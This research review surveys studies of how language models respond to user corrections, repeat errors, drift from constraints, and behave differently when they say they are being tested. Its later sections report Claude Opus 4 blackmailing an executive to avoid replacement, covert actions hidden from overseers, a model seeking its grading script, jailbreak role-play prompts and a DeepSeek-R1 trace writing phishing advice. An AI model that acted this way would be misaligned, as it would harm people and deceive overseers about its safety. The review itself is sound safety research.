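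The method takes a lot of computation because it requires re-running an agent from every step, and the researchers collected these outcomes separately for each agent and set of tasks. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. An agent's stated confidence was a poor substitute. Gemma stated a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, and a system that used only stated confidence achieved at most about a third of the full system's gain on AppWorld. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and also found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

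## Telling a model that it is wrong or repeating itself

The systems in the previous section could learn from thousands of earlier runs when to send a message. A person in a chat sees a bad answer, or the same bad answer again, and says so. The model often apologizes, which sounds like an admission of error, so the person may reasonably expect the answer to have changed too.

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested how models respond to scripted disagreement. They wrote 210 questions in seven domains, including health, law and history, divided equally between facts, explanations and advice. Each of 14 models answered every question once. The researchers then attached different challenges to that same answer, so that any difference between the replies came from the challenge. The challenges disputed the claim, its evidence, the model's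 competence or its right to give advice, and came in three strengths, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The study covered 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies.

Another model labelled each reply on four layers.

| Layer | Possible labels | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Claim outcome | Maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced | Maintained, 65.0% |
| Authority positioning | The model stands by its own authority, defers to an outside expert or source, or yields to the user | Own authority, 75.0% |
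| Social strategy | Validates the user (with an apology, praise or agreement), stays neutral or pushes back | Validates, 85.1% |
| Evidential support | Bare assertion, reasoning, appeal to a general authority or a named source | Reasoning, 55.9% |

The typical reply therefore told users they had a point and then repeated the original claim. Only 1.5% of replies replaced the claim with a different one.

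About a third of replies (32.7%) contained an explicit apology. Of those, 58.7% kept the original claim unchanged, compared with 68.1% of replies without an apology. The association was weak (Cramér's V was 0.09, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). In one exchange, a user disputed the date the Berlin Wall fell, and the model agreed, apologized for its error and gave the same date again, 1989.

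Keeping the claim was usually right. Two other models rated about 96% of the first answers to the fact questions correct, so most challenges to facts were unjustified. But a user who reads "I apologize for the error" can't tell from those words whether the model has corrected anything. Stronger challenges led to more apologies (42.4% of replies, against 22.5% for mild ones) but not to a corresponding rise in revised claims.

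Models differed widely. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. Grok 4.1 and the Qwen models kept their claims in at least 90% of replies, while Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept theirs in only 34% to 41%. When these last three apologized, they gave way more often than they held firm, but they gave way often overall, so even for them an apology may have added little information.

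The exact shares depend on what counts as softening a claim rather than keeping it. Two human annotators gave the same claim label to only 69% of a sample of replies, though they agreed more often on whether the model had kept or dropped its claim.

### Giving up a correct answer

Some models fail in the opposite way and abandon correct answers when a user merely sounds doubtful. Alnasser and colleagues cite the 2024 FlipFlop experiment, in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?" and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

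A model is sometimes right to reverse its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a correct answer although the user has offered no new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Training a model to resist unsupported yielding can make it worse at rational updating.

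*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured how often the same pushback turned right answers wrong and wrong answers right. When the models were right, they switched to a wrong answer 41.8% of the time (Qwen) and 43.1% (Llama). When they were wrong, they switched to the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. By the same break-even rule as for interventions in an agent's run, challenging every answer would raise Qwen's accuracy only on questions where it gets more than 0.418/(0.125 + 0.418), or 77%, wrong. The most damaging wording also differed between the models. "Are you sure?" swayed Qwen more than an emotional appeal did, and the reverse was true of Llama.

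*Not One Belief* found the same imbalance on short factual questions. Challenging models without offering an alternative answer made them abandon correct answers, but neither this nor asking again corrected wrong ones.

Larger models don't all behave this way. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models, comparing each conversation in which a user challenged the model with an identical one with the challenge removed. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish these behaviours. How easily a model gave way to a user who asserted the opposite verdict also barely predicted how it responded to a user who only expressed doubt.

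A neutral prompt to check can help on average. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents that had broken a rule often complied when asked "can you double-check that?", and those that had complied stayed compliant 80% to 100% of the time. GLM was an exception, as some of its compliant answers became violations and its violations persisted. The study didn't test this explanation, but a rule may be easier to recheck than a fact because the model can compare its answer with the rule, whereas a second attempt to recall a fact draws on the same memory as the first.

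Good feedback doesn't guarantee a correction either. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), one model wrote targeted feedback with access to nearly complete correct answers, and a second model then tried the problem again. The accuracy of models including Claude 3.7 still levelled off below what they would have reached by using all the feedback.

### Whether the error comes back

There is less evidence on whether an error stays fixed after a user points it out. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found that agents resolved 91.49% of the problems after the developer objected and only 2.99% without being told. These figures describe how each episode ended, so they don't show whether the agent made the same mistake again later.

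Coding problems may also be easier to repair than other complaints. *UXBench Pro* (2026) had assistants write new replies at points where real conversations had gone wrong, and an automated judge rated 42.9% of them satisfactory. The rate was 54.8% for factual errors, but about 32% for bad formatting and about 33% for wordiness. Those two problems were much more common in the benchmark than factual errors.

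*SecondChance* (2026) gave agents a plan for repairing an earlier error and checked whether they undid the repair before the end of the task. They did so in 13 of 84 corrected runs on one benchmark, 4 of 58 on another and 1 of 26 on a third, or about 11% overall.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) found that repeated actions were harder to stop in coding agents. The researchers built ToolPulse, a program that watches an agent fix software bugs and adds a message when it detects a bad pattern, such as the same tool call with the same arguments three times in a row. Across 1,080 runs with three models, ToolPulse flagged this repetition 164 times, all in 34 of the runs. The agent switched to something else immediately after 80 of the flags, but in 60 of those cases it repeated itself again later in the task. Only 20 of the 164 flags, or 12%, were followed by a lasting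 stop.

Agents responded better to messages about longer detours. They took useful corrective action after 100 of 110 valid flags for repeatedly failing without trying to recover, and after 699 of 1,134 for persisting with an unproductive strategy. Overall, short reminders led to useful responses to 67.8% of flags, compared with 52.6% to 59.2% for more elaborate advice. But another model judged whether a response was useful from at most three later steps, and agents fixed about the same share of bugs as they did without ToolPulse.

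Agents sometimes stop repeating themselves without a reminder. In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues ran their detector on runs without reminders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made two identical calls in a row three times, and each time it moved on and did not repeat a call again. With reminders, it moved on immediately after 58% to 89% of such repetitions, depending on the detector. Three cases are too few to show that the reminders did harm, but they show that an agent that stops after a reminder might have stopped anyway. In another pilot task, an agent without reminders installed a missing software package, while a reminded agent first tried to write code to work around its absence.

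To measure how much naming an error reduces its recurrence, researchers could copy one conversation many times just after an error. The user would name the error in half of the copies and make a neutral remark in the other half, and the researchers would count how often the error returned in each half. None of the studies above makes this comparison with a user's complaint and a current chat model, so they can't show the size of the effect.

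### Agents that notice their own loops

An agent can also discover on its own that it is repeating itself. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), models started on one Wikipedia page and tried to reach another by clicking at most 30 links. The prompt at each step lists the pages visited so far. The researchers counted any return to an earlier page as a loop.

Researchers read 18 reasoning traces from each of two models and found loops in 66% of Gemini 3's and 61% of Claude Opus 4.5's. In nearly all the traces with loops, the model wrote that it was revisiting a page, but it often kept alternating between neighbouring pages until it ran out of clicks.

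For example, in one game Claude Opus 4.5 was looking for Rojhuwas, a village in India, and had reached the page for Beri, a town in the same region. The page had two links, one to "Berry", the fruit, and one back to "Beri". The model chose Beri. Two steps later it wrote, "This seems like a loop", but chose Beri again because a page about fruit seemed even less likely to lead to an Indian village. It tried Berry at the next step and eventually lost.

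This incident is weaker evidence than it seems. The model may have tracked its position correctly and had no good move, so a better response to the loop might not have won the game. The model changed course one step after mentioning the loop, but a single run can't show whether the remark caused the change. In the procedure Ziomek and colleagues describe, each new prompt contains the list of visited pages but not the model's earlier reasoning, so a statement such as "I am in a loop" could directly affect only the next click.

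Gemini 3 provides a counterexample. In one game, it went from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at steps 9 and 15 without mentioning that it was repeating itself. At step 26 it wrote that it was stuck around Athens, chose "Ephesus" to break the loop, and won.

Recovery after looping depended heavily on the difficulty of the game. Gemini 3 looped in 13% of easy games and won 62% of the games in which it looped. On hard games, it looped in 86% and won only 10% of those. For Claude Opus 4.5 on hard games, the success rate after looping is 1% in the main text and 12% in the appendix. The higher figure must be nearly right, because the model won 18 of 100 hard games and looped in 92. Even if it won all eight games without a loop, it won ten of the 92 with one, or 11%. Hard games probably cause both loops and losses, so the low success rates are weak evidence that models fail to act on loops they detect.

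Agents outside this game also restate a problem without solving it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "I am giving up" at turn 71 and then repeated that intention instead of stopping. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that agents keep repeating tool calls that return the same result, even when summaries of their history are designed to preserve past actions. DeLoop addresses this by training the model on cases where it escaped a loop on its own.

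### Earlier errors as text to copy

Naming an error leaves the error in the conversation, where the model may copy it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The experiment compares the probability that a model writes a particular wrong tool call before and after the transcript records that the call failed:

corrective gain = log P(failed call, before) − log P(failed call, after).

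In all six models, the record of the failure made the failed call more likely (a negative gain). Among four candidate calls, its average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had received the call. This separated the effect of having the call in the transcript from the effect of learning that it failed. The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the damage. A longer error message that named the right argument made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls.

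Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B complete 24 tasks on its own, with different ways of handling a failed call.

| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and error message stay | 31% | 42% |
| They stay, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A description of the failure replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
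| The failed step disappears from the transcript | 80% | 33% |
| They stay, but software blocks the same text | 8% | 42% |

The instruction's effect on repetition could be due to chance, but the instruction did help the model solve more tasks, for reasons Gumaan could not identify. Deleting the failure was worst because the model always chose the most probable next token, so once the failure was gone, it received the same input as before and produced the same call. Some randomness in the choice of tokens would weaken this effect.

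These models are tiny by current standards. Within each model family, the larger version copied less, and Gumaan declines to predict what happens at 8 or 70 billion parameters. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for larger models that answer questions about videos. Average accuracy across 18 models was 39.3% when the clues to a question arrived one at a time and the model replied after each, compared with 50.0% when the same clues came in a single list.

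The models' own earlier replies caused part of this loss. Deleting them before the final answer raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points in all six models tested. Planting a wrong guess among the replies lowered accuracy by 28.9 points in Qwen3-VL-8B but by only 2.2 in GPT-4.1. Deletion helped here but backfired in Gumaan's test, probably because the video questions had gained new clues since the early replies, so the model no longer had the same input that led to its first guess.

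A complaint that quotes the model's error can make the problem worse. In Gumaan's test, models were more likely to retry a failed call when the error message repeated it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a wrong answer repeated in the context with no named source swayed models more often (91.6%) than the same pressure from one named speaker (51.3%). Neither result comes from a user saying "stop telling me X", but both suggest that describing the desired answer may work better than repeating the unwanted one.

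### Rules that models can recite and still break

A user may correct a model by giving it a standing rule, such as a word limit or a ban on bullet points. Models follow these rules less reliably as a conversation continues. *SEQUOR* (2026) gave models a single instruction at the start of a 50-turn conversation, and their average accuracy in following it dropped by 26% between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, dropped in accuracy by at most 12% in this test and in two others where the instructions changed.

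Models can break constraints they still remember, so forgetting is not a sufficient explanation. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models developed ideas under fixed constraints while a user pressed for changes. When asked at the end, the models restated the constraints with 97.3% accuracy, even though many of their ideas violated them. The paper calls this "knows-but-violates", and it resembles monitoring without control, which Nelson and Narens described. Of the runs that drifted, 72% had started drifting by the second turn, so length was not the main cause. The models restated the constraints only after finishing, so the result doesn't show whether restating them earlier would have helped.

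*StateWise* (2026) tested that order in Llama-3.1-8B. The model obeyed 88.7% of the active constraints at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Adding a system prompt that told it to write out the current constraints before each answer lowered the share it obeyed by about 21 points and made it slightly more likely to follow constraints that the user had withdrawn. This was probably because the model left out some rules and invented others, so its lists matched the real constraints only 0.3% of the time. A model that can restate its rules accurately might still benefit from doing so.

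### Corrections that end with the session

Correcting a model in a chat changes the text it reads but not its weights, so without a memory system, a new conversation starts as if the correction had never happened. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) confirmed this with four models that almost never refused a set of harmful prompts. After criticism, the models acknowledged the harm and agreed with the critic in all 6,377 cases. When the researchers submitted the original prompts in new sessions, on the same day and a week later, the models again answered at least 99% of them.

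Agents that save notes about their users for use in later chats can carry forward errors as well as corrections. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that telling such an agent to edit its notes worked better than taking a claim back in conversation. Two turns of editing reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent system and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, although about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes.

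## When a model says it is being tested

A model can comment on its work, as when an agent writes "This seems like a loop." It can also comment on its situation, for example by writing in its reasoning trace that a scenario looks staged. If models behave better after such remarks, they will look safer in safety tests than they are in ordinary use.

In a 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic found a large correlation between whether its model Claude Opus 4 said it was being tested and whether it committed blackmail. The model acted as an email agent at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The prompt told the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it said the scenario was a test.

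These figures can't show that the statement prevented blackmail, because the runs were grouped by what the model said. Something else, such as reasoning focused on the threat of replacement, may have influenced both the statement and the choice, or the model may have added the statement after it had already chosen.

Comparisons across many prompts can also mislead, because the type of request can affect both how often a model mentions a test and how often it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests for weapons instructions and 10% of milder requests, whether or not it mentions a test. It mentions one in 20% of runs on the weapons requests and in 2% of runs on the milder ones. With equal numbers of each, the model refuses in 83% of the runs that mention a test and 46% of those that don't, a 37-point gap that comes entirely from the difference in requests.

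### Refusals and blackmail in the same model

*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026), a collaboration between the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), studied how open-weight models' behavior correlates with their statements that they are being tested. It reports that such statements raised refusals by Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on FORTRESS, a benchmark of detailed and fairly realistic harmful requests. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026), which reuses the method, about 3% to 6% of runs in the earlier study stated awareness, and those runs refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often.

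How much this inflates a safety score depends on both numbers. If a share s of runs state awareness, and those runs refuse g points more often than the rest, the overall refusal rate is higher by

s × g

than it would be without the gap. At the top of both ranges, that is 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points, even if the statement caused the whole gap. On these figures, stated awareness could have changed the average refusal rate only slightly, although the effect would grow if models made such statements more often.

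To remove differences between requests, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compared runs on the same FORTRESS question in which the model did and did not say it was being tested. The difference in refusal rates varied a great deal between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in its training. Runs on the same question can also differ in other ways, so the statement might accompany a refusal without causing it.

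UK AISI found that, in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Kimi K2.5 blackmailed at similar rates whether or not it said it was being tested. It said so in about a quarter of runs. In another scenario, built around an email about funding, it said so in only about 7% of runs, and it again behaved similarly with or without the statement.

This contradicts the result for Claude Opus 4 less directly than it seems to. Anthropic compared runs in which the model said the scenario was real with runs in which it said it was a test, while AISI compared runs in which the model said it was being tested with runs in which it didn't mention the possibility. Aranguri notes in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* that Kimi K2.5 rarely writes that a request is genuine, and usually does so only after expressing doubt about it. The runs with no mention of a test may therefore include many in which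 the model recognized the test without saying so. A model can also raise the possibility of a test in its reasoning and then dismiss it, which puts the run in the "aware" group even though the model went on to treat the scenario as real.

The prompt affects how often models say they are being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) surveyed open-weight models on agentic misalignment scenarios and found that most of them almost never mentioned being tested. Removing instructions to reflect from the system prompt eliminated such statements even in capable models. Anthropic's prompt included instructions to reflect on this question, so its figures are for a model that had to take a position on whether it was being tested, which many models don't do unprompted.

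### Removing and inserting the statement

Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, edited reasoning traces and measured covert actions, which a model hides from the people overseeing it. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed test-related reasoning, and less common when they inserted it into traces that lacked it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo described the results in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025).

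This is better evidence than a correlation, although the inserted passages came from the model's other transcripts and so were off-policy. Hobbhahn calls the change statistically clear but incomplete, and suggests that the test may be only one of several considerations the model weighs, or that deleting the visible words may leave the model's internal recognition of the test in place.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the largest published effects in *Evaluation Faking*. They gave 313 harmful requests to 17 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. They put the requests inside a role-play jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. Then they started the model's reasoning with "The user seems to be evaluating my safety and testing my boundaries here ..." and let the model continue from there.

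The share of safe replies rose by an average of 33 percentage points. The increase varied widely between models, as the results for these seven show. The last column gives the results of repeating the experiment with a longer system prompt, which included a statement that no evaluation or monitoring was taking place.

| Model | Safe replies, original | Safe replies, with the inserted opening | Change (points) | Change when the prompt denied any test (points) |
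|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 96% | +87 | +82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 74% | +71 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26% | 95% | +69 | +55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% | 90% | +18 | +25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 16% | +11 | +10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 8% | +7 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2% | 9% | +7 | +7 |

The eight reasoning models gained 51 points on average, and the other nine gained 17. This might be because training has taught reasoning models to base their replies on what they write first, while the others wrote a trace only because the prompt told them to. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, hardly changed, so such training isn't enough by itself.

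The inserted opening also brings up safety before the model has considered the request, and it ends with "So I should", which prompts the model to state an intention to behave well. A useful control would begin with "The user seems to be asking for something harmful" and also end with "So I should". If that raised safe replies just as much, the mention of a test would have added nothing. The experiment therefore shows that an early sentence about a safety test can control the replies of some models, but the models' own remarks, which are more tentative, may have less effect.

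A more specific explanation for DeepSeek-R1's small gain is that its replies often depart from the conclusions in its own traces, so inserting a thought about a test can't do much. Fan and colleagues looked at cases where a trace both recognized an evaluation and leaned towards refusing. Averaged over the models they examined, the reply was safe in 63.2% of these cases, but for DeepSeek-R1 it was safe in only 5.6%. In one trace, the model concluded that it had to decline to write an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. It then wrote the advice anyway, in the voice of the character that the jailbreak had assigned to it.

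### A null result, and what removal can miss

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), by contrast, found that inserting or removing statements that the model is being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also contrasts this finding with that of Aranguri and Bloom.

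If removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning has only a small effect on its behaviour, recognizing the test may matter little, or it may affect behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, demonstrated the second possibility in model organisms trained to write type hints (optional notes in Python code that give the kind of value a variable holds) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled the reasoning until a detector found no mention of a test. The main model, a version of Nemotron, still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65.3 points more often.

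These models learned their habit from special training, so little can be inferred about ordinary models from the sizes of the gaps. But the gaps do show that a null result from removal can't rule out an effect of awareness. Insertion is less open to this objection, but it can also miss an effect if the model already recognizes the test in every run, because the added sentence then gives it no new information.

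### Tests of ability and tests of safety

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) divides the remarks about being tested in Qwen3-32B's traces into two kinds. In the first, the model writes that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions, and doing well on that test means doing what the prompt asks. In the second, it writes that the user is testing its boundaries, and doing well means refusing if the request is harmful.

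The model's behaviour matched this difference. On FORTRESS, its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it said its ability was being tested than when it said its safety was being tested. The gap appeared in every steering condition the researchers tried.

That gap is a correlation, and a harmless-looking request might prompt both the remark about ability and the compliance. The researchers therefore took runs in which the model hadn't said it was being tested and inserted one of 11 statements at the start of its reasoning. Ten of the statements shifted compliance in the predicted direction. This is good evidence that the content of the statement affects compliance, at least in this model. It also fits the results of Fan and colleagues, who inserted an opening that described a safety test and found that it made most models refuse more.

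The distinction matters to developers who try to suppress evaluation awareness before running a safety test. If they halve the overall rate of remarks about being tested, they could remove mostly the remarks about tests of ability and leave almost all of the ones that raise refusals. The model would then seem much less aware of being tested, but its safety score could be just as inflated as before.

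Models also make different remarks on different tests. Donnelly and colleagues had another model read the traces of Qwen3.5-27B and flag statements that someone intends to evaluate Qwen, as well as statements that the prompt looks like a test question. These two categories only partly overlap with the categories of ability and safety tests.

| Prompts | States an intent to evaluate | States that this is a test question |
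|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 1.5% | 44.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| SG-Bench, jailbreak version | 29.5% | 6.0% |
| Agentic misalignment scenarios | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The last row gives some reason to doubt that these remarks identify tests, because the model made them in a fair number of WildChat conversations, which no researcher had staged. Some of the remarks are probably mistakes, but others may be correct, since WildChat's users were anonymous and some really were trying out jailbreaks.

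A remark such as "the user might be testing the boundaries" can be true of a real user with bad intentions. Fan and colleagues give that remark, by QwQ-32B, as an example of a model recognizing an evaluation. If the model would also write it and refuse in ordinary use, its caution carries over and the test score isn't inflated. Suspecting that a blackmail scenario is fictional is different, because the suspicion would not arise, or would be wrong, if a real company gave the model access to its email. A commenter on *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* raises this difficulty and suggests that studies have reached different results partly because some examined suspicions closer to the first kind and others examined suspicions closer to the second.

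### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models could by themselves explain much of the conflict between studies. With the same requests and the same inserted opening, Fan and colleagues measured a gain of 87 points in QwQ-32B and 7 points in DeepSeek-R1. A study that used only QwQ-32B would therefore have reported a much larger effect than one that used only models like DeepSeek-R1.

Differences between models can't explain the results for Kimi K2.5, which refused more often on FORTRESS when it said it was being tested but blackmailed about as often whether or not it said so. The difference between the tasks is a more likely reason. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, and a remark about someone testing the model's boundaries may prompt a refusal. In the blackmail scenario, nobody asks for anything harmful. The model has to identify without prompting that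 an available action is wrong, and reasoning that the scenario is a test could just as well lead it to treat the action as harmless. However, both results compare runs grouped by whether the model happened to make the statement, so neither measures the statement's causal effect.

Some experiments leave little room for an effect. Qwen2.5-72B already gave safe replies to 72% of the jailbroken requests, so that rate could rise by at most 28 percentage points, and it rose by 18. Similarly, covert actions can't become much rarer in a model that seldom takes them. But DeepSeek-R1 could have gained 99 points, so a lack of room doesn't explain its result.

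Averaging over both kinds of statement can also hide an effect. Suppose that inserting remarks about a test of ability raises compliance by 15 points, and remarks about a test of safety lower it by 15. A study that inserts equal numbers of each will find an average effect of zero, even though both kinds changed the model's behaviour. The Qwen3-32B result makes this a serious possibility for any experiment that treats all statements of test awareness alike, including experiments that remove them.

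Where the statement appears may also matter. Fan and colleagues put theirs at the very start of the reasoning, before the model had considered the request. A later remark may come after the model has settled on its answer. In Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes showed that models often keep writing out their reasoning after they have settled on a final answer, and that stopping at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. How often this happened depended on task difficulty. If a clearly harmful request is an easy case, the model could decide to refuse within the first few sentences, and editing a later remark would change nothing. This is an inference, because the probes tracked answers to questions, not decisions to refuse or to blackmail.

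Two of these explanations, differences between models and differences between kinds of statement, have direct experimental support, because researchers varied each while holding the other and the task fixed. Nobody has done the same for the task or for the statement's position in the trace. To test both, an experimenter could take one model with a known response to such statements, such as QwQ-32B, and insert the same two remarks, one about ability and one about safety, into both a refusal benchmark and the blackmail scenario. Each remark would appear at the start of some traces and just before the action in others. A neutral sentence in the same positions would show how much the interruption itself changes the model's behavior.

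### How such statements become more common in training

The size of any effect on safety scores depends on how often models say they are being tested, and the rate rose during 2025. Hobbhahn recalls first seeing unprompted statements of this kind in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated awareness in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models.

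Training can produce a similar rise within a single model. During one large reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, the rate rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. The late checkpoint also reasoned about what the data set rewarded, and regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. This seems to come from training on graded tasks, where knowing about the grader can help a model earn reward. At a rate of 20.6%, a refusal gap of 18 points would raise a safety score by 3.7 points, more than three times the earlier maximum. However, nobody has shown that this model had such a gap.

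Training meant to make models safer can have the same effect. Hobbhahn reports that some of the alignment training in the study by Schoen and colleagues at least doubled how often OpenAI's o3 said it was being tested. The researchers had removed examples that mentioned evaluation from the training data, so copying such remarks can't be the whole cause.

Outsiders can trace the rise step by step in OLMo 3, a family of open models, but not in closed models, because OLMo 3's developers release checkpoints from every stage of training. After pretraining on general text, the model goes through three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then rewards answers that pass a program's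 check.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* sampled eight replies to each of 444 harmful requests at many checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of reasoning traces mentioned a test. The rate rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and fell sharply with direct preference optimization (DPO). It rose again during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), by a factor of about 1.5 on average and 2 to 2.5 on the FORTRESS benchmark.

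The example replies explain the first rise well. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data, 21% of the SFT replies stated awareness of being tested. DeepSeek-R1 wrote those replies, so OLMo probably learned to make such statements by imitating it.

The fall during DPO is harder to explain. On the same prompts, 8% of the preferred replies stated awareness, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. The study suggests that the rate fell because 8% is still much lower than 21%. But as a commenter points out, DPO learns from the contrast within each pair, and the contrast here favours stating awareness. Some other difference between the preferred and rejected replies may have pushed the rate down.

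Heidari and colleagues measured the same stages on 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, with three replies to each prompt. The table shows the share of replies with any sign of stated awareness. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

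Both studies found a clear rise after SFT and another by the end of training. In the larger model, Heidari and colleagues found no fall after DPO, but the other study found one. The studies used different prompts and instructions for the model that judged the traces, which may explain the difference. DPO may also have changed how OLMo reasons about harmful requests in particular.

Imitation can't easily explain the rise in stated awareness during RLVR, because that stage rewards correct answers and gives the model no example replies to copy. Aranguri and Bloom found that OLMo 3.1 stated awareness nearly twice as often as OLMo 3. The two models differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR, so more RLVR appears to be enough to cause the rise. The refusal gap on matched FORTRESS questions also seemed to widen during RLVR, but it fluctuated so much between checkpoints that the trend is uncertain.

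The rate at which models spontaneously mention being evaluated doesn't always rise from one model to the next. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AISI tests in which it fell from 11.0% in Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3% in Claude Opus 4.6, even though the newer model was much better at identifying tests when asked afterwards.

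## Recognising a test without saying so

Claude Opus 4.6 may have recognised many tests without mentioning them, or it may not have considered whether it was being tested until someone raised the possibility. Counting statements about testing in reasoning traces can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers also look for evaluation awareness in a model's activations.

Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. If models can recognise tests without saying so, the results aren't guaranteed to be sound even when a model rarely mentions being tested.

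### How a probe for tests works

Heidari and colleagues built a probe for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They started with 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The prompts in each pair set the same task, but one presents it as ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other as a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:").

A network processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations. At each layer, the researchers took the activations at the last token of every prompt and averaged the differences within the pairs:

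v = average of (activations for the ordinary version − activations for the test version).

The subtraction mostly cancels out the shared task and leaves a direction, v, related to the framing. They scaled v to length 1 and scored each new prompt as a · v, where a is the prompt's activations. A higher score means the activations are more like those for ordinary use and less like those for a test.

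They then tried the probe on prompts unrelated to the pairs, 100 from the MASK honesty benchmark and 100 from WildChat, and repeated this with ten random samples. In every model, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7. Random directions did not separate the two sets this way.

That figure comes from the best of many layers. At several layers of the OLMo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the probe ranked the prompts the wrong way round. In Nemotron, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that. Early layers tend to carry information about the words themselves, so Nemotron's result looks more like sensitivity to wording than recognition of a test.

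### Tests or the format of tests

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark prompts differ from WildChat conversations in topic, style and length. They cite Devbunova, who warns in a 2026 paper that a probe may respond to the format of a prompt. They argue that the 16 pairs match in topic, style and length, so the direction is unlikely to reflect those features.

Matching the pairs answers only part of the objection. It limits what goes into the direction, but the researchers still judged the probe by how well it distinguished MASK from WildChat, and even a slight sensitivity to formal instructions would help it do that. A harder test would be to rewrite benchmark questions as casual chat and real users' requests in benchmark style, then check whether the scores still separated the two sources.

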